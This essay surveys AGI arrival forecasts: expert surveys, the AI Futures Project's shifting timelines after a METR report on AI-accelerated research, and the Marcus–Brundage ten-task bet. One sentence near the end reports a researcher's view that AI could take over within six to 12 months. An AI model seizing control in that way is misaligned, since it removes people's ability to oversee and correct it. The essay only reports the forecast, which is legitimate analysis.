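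In 2023 AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also asked when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. The forum post *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…* gives the combined forecasts.

| Chance of arrival | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
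| 10% | 2027 | 2037 |
| 50% | 2047 | 2116 |

The survey's median dates for when machines could do every task and every occupation are 69 years apart. They should be close together, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and a machine that could do every task could presumably do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what would be feasible. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of a surgeon or a teacher, while "task" makes them think of something smaller. People can therefore cite the survey as evidence either that experts expect human-level AI by mid-century or that they don't expect it this century.

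A more recent survey defined AGI much more precisely. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly questions a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and "superforecasters", who did well in earlier forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked them when AGI would arrive, rather than whether scaling would produce it. To count as AGI, a commercial system had to outperform 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks they do. It also had to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

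According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

It would be easy to misquote this as an even chance of AGI by 2050. Half of 80% is only 40%, and the overall chance does not reach 50% until about 2057. (That figure is rough, because it multiplies the medians of two separate answers.)

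Panellists had to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Such questions are easy to misreport, because a forecaster who expects a quarter of a panel to choose an answer is not giving that answer a 25% chance of being correct. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement of the panel, because of an error involving such a question.

### Forecasts that lengthened and then shortened

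The AI Futures Project published the scenario "AI 2027" in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon becomes far more capable than people. The authors had chosen 2027 as the single most likely year, but two of them, Eli Lifland and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, each thought that AGI would more likely than not arrive after 2027. Many readers nevertheless took the scenario as a confident prediction.

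The table shows the year by which each man gave AGI a 50% chance of existing. They define AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The figures up to January 2026 are from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that their forecasts then shortened by a year and a half, so the last row subtracts that amount.

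| When they made the forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| Second half of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts moved later during 2025, partly because the group built a new model of AI progress. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of programming three to five years later than the old model had, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less in the meantime.

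The timelines shortened again in the spring because METR's time horizons were growing faster than expected. Kokotajlo also lowered his standard for when a model could replace a company's programmers. He had thought it would need an 80% time horizon of three years, but Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut this to one year. Sceptics are often accused of doing the opposite and raising the standard after each success. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough, and began using other evidence, such as how much AI speeds up programmers.

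The sharpest change came on 10 November, in response to METR's assessment of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that METR had spent 11 weeks on it. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had gained about 29 points a year on a combined index of tests, up from about 15. That is a 1.9-fold acceleration, although other assumptions about the difficulty of the questions gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. That share is about 0.7 times the old rate, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before.

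Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define its arrival as the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI.

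This milestone concerns only AI research, so it is not AGI. The same forecasters give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would satisfy most performance-based definitions of AGI.

Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, most of which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. Their agreement offers only limited reassurance, because the methods rely on METR's estimate, on Anthropic's own figures or on people's impressions of how much AI helps them. If AI caused 40% of the extra speed instead of 80%, its contribution would be a 1.4-fold acceleration rather than 1.7-fold. METR's public report leaves out some of the evidence, including METR's reasons for thinking that growth in computing power could not explain the acceleration.

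Other people changed their minds at about the same time. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks AI could take over within six to 12 months. They were reacting to the same METR report, so their revisions add much less evidence than the same number of independent studies would.

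### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

On 30 December 2024 Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, made a bet about what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set ten tasks:

1. Watch a new film, follow the plot twists and know when to laugh.
2. Read a new novel and reliably answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
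3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
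8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same condition.
9. Make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, also on that condition.
10. Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks. The AI can be tailored somewhat to each task, using around $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work, but ten completely separate systems would not count. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Those stakes are fair only if Brundage has about a 91% chance of winning. In an early snapshot of Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 forecasters gave him a 17% chance.

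There is no official count yet, because the bet is still open and the judges may take months to decide after it closes. Published results are most relevant to three of the tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence for the task involving new video games, although the games in ARC-AGI-3 are much simpler than most that people buy. Astra also put OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof into a form that a computer could check, but the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20, from different areas of mathematics. The Navier–Stokes proof itself might count as a Nobel-calibre discovery, but the judges would have to decide whether Buckmaster's disputed contribution breaks the condition about human help.

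Brundage wins only if AI fails no more than two tasks, so it must produce at least one prize-worthy book, screenplay or discovery. He could still win if AI failed both writing tasks, provided the judges accepted a discovery and AI completed every other task.

Marcus and Brundage expected ordinary adults to manage only four of the ten tasks. A reader commented that some of the others were closer to superintelligence than to AGI. The bet will be more informative if Brundage wins, because he would lose even if a system did seven of the tasks, which is more than almost any person could do.

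Even so, fixing the criteria in advance makes it harder for people to choose a standard that suits the result. Otherwise, when a system passes a test, enthusiasts can call the test decisive and sceptics can say that it never measured intelligence. Marcus and Brundage disagreed about what would happen, but they agreed beforehand that eight successes would be strong evidence of generality, so neither can now easily dismiss such a result.

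Written criteria still need interpreting, and "Pulitzer-caliber" will always be partly a matter of taste. Marcus and Brundage have already clarified the standard for obituaries and softened the one for proofs, after a mathematician raised concerns. But readers can see these changes and judge whether they favour one side, which is impossible when the original standard was never written down.

### How far to trust the forecasters

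Forecasts about AI have missed in both directions. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any individual human by around the end of 2025. Marcus offered to bet against it in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and the investor Damion Hankejh offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk was wrong, as the best commercial models in March 2026 could hardly get past the opening levels of games that members of the public had completed.

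The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made the opposite mistake and underestimated progress. In its spring survey, experts' median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. METR reported a horizon of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

The AI Futures Project has both overestimated and underestimated the speed of AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the speed in their scenario, which they later raised to about 75%. The acceleration they had given less than a 4% chance then happened. They deserve credit for publishing forecasts precise enough to be proved wrong, but their record is a reason to treat the November dates as very uncertain.

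Forecasters' financial and other interests also matter. A company that sells AI gains when people believe AGI is near. A professor whose method has gone out of fashion may hope that scaling will fail, and 79% of those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning said the topic was relevant to their own research. Marcus is well known as a sceptic, while the AI Futures Project wants governments and companies to slow AI down, which is easier to argue for if the danger is close. These interests are a reason to give more weight to the evidence forecasters publish than to their confidence, though they do not show that any of them is wrong.

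Expertise also helps with only part of the question. Researchers may know far better than the public whether a training method is nearing its limits, but they have no special authority over what "AGI" ought to mean. If AAAI's respondents had in mind a machine that learns as efficiently as a person, some of them might have answered differently about a machine that does most paid work, without changing their view of the technology. To find out whether researchers consider today's systems a step toward AGI, a survey would need to define AGI, then ask whether a system that met the definition would probably contain a language model and how much longer it would take to build without the AI systems that now help with research.
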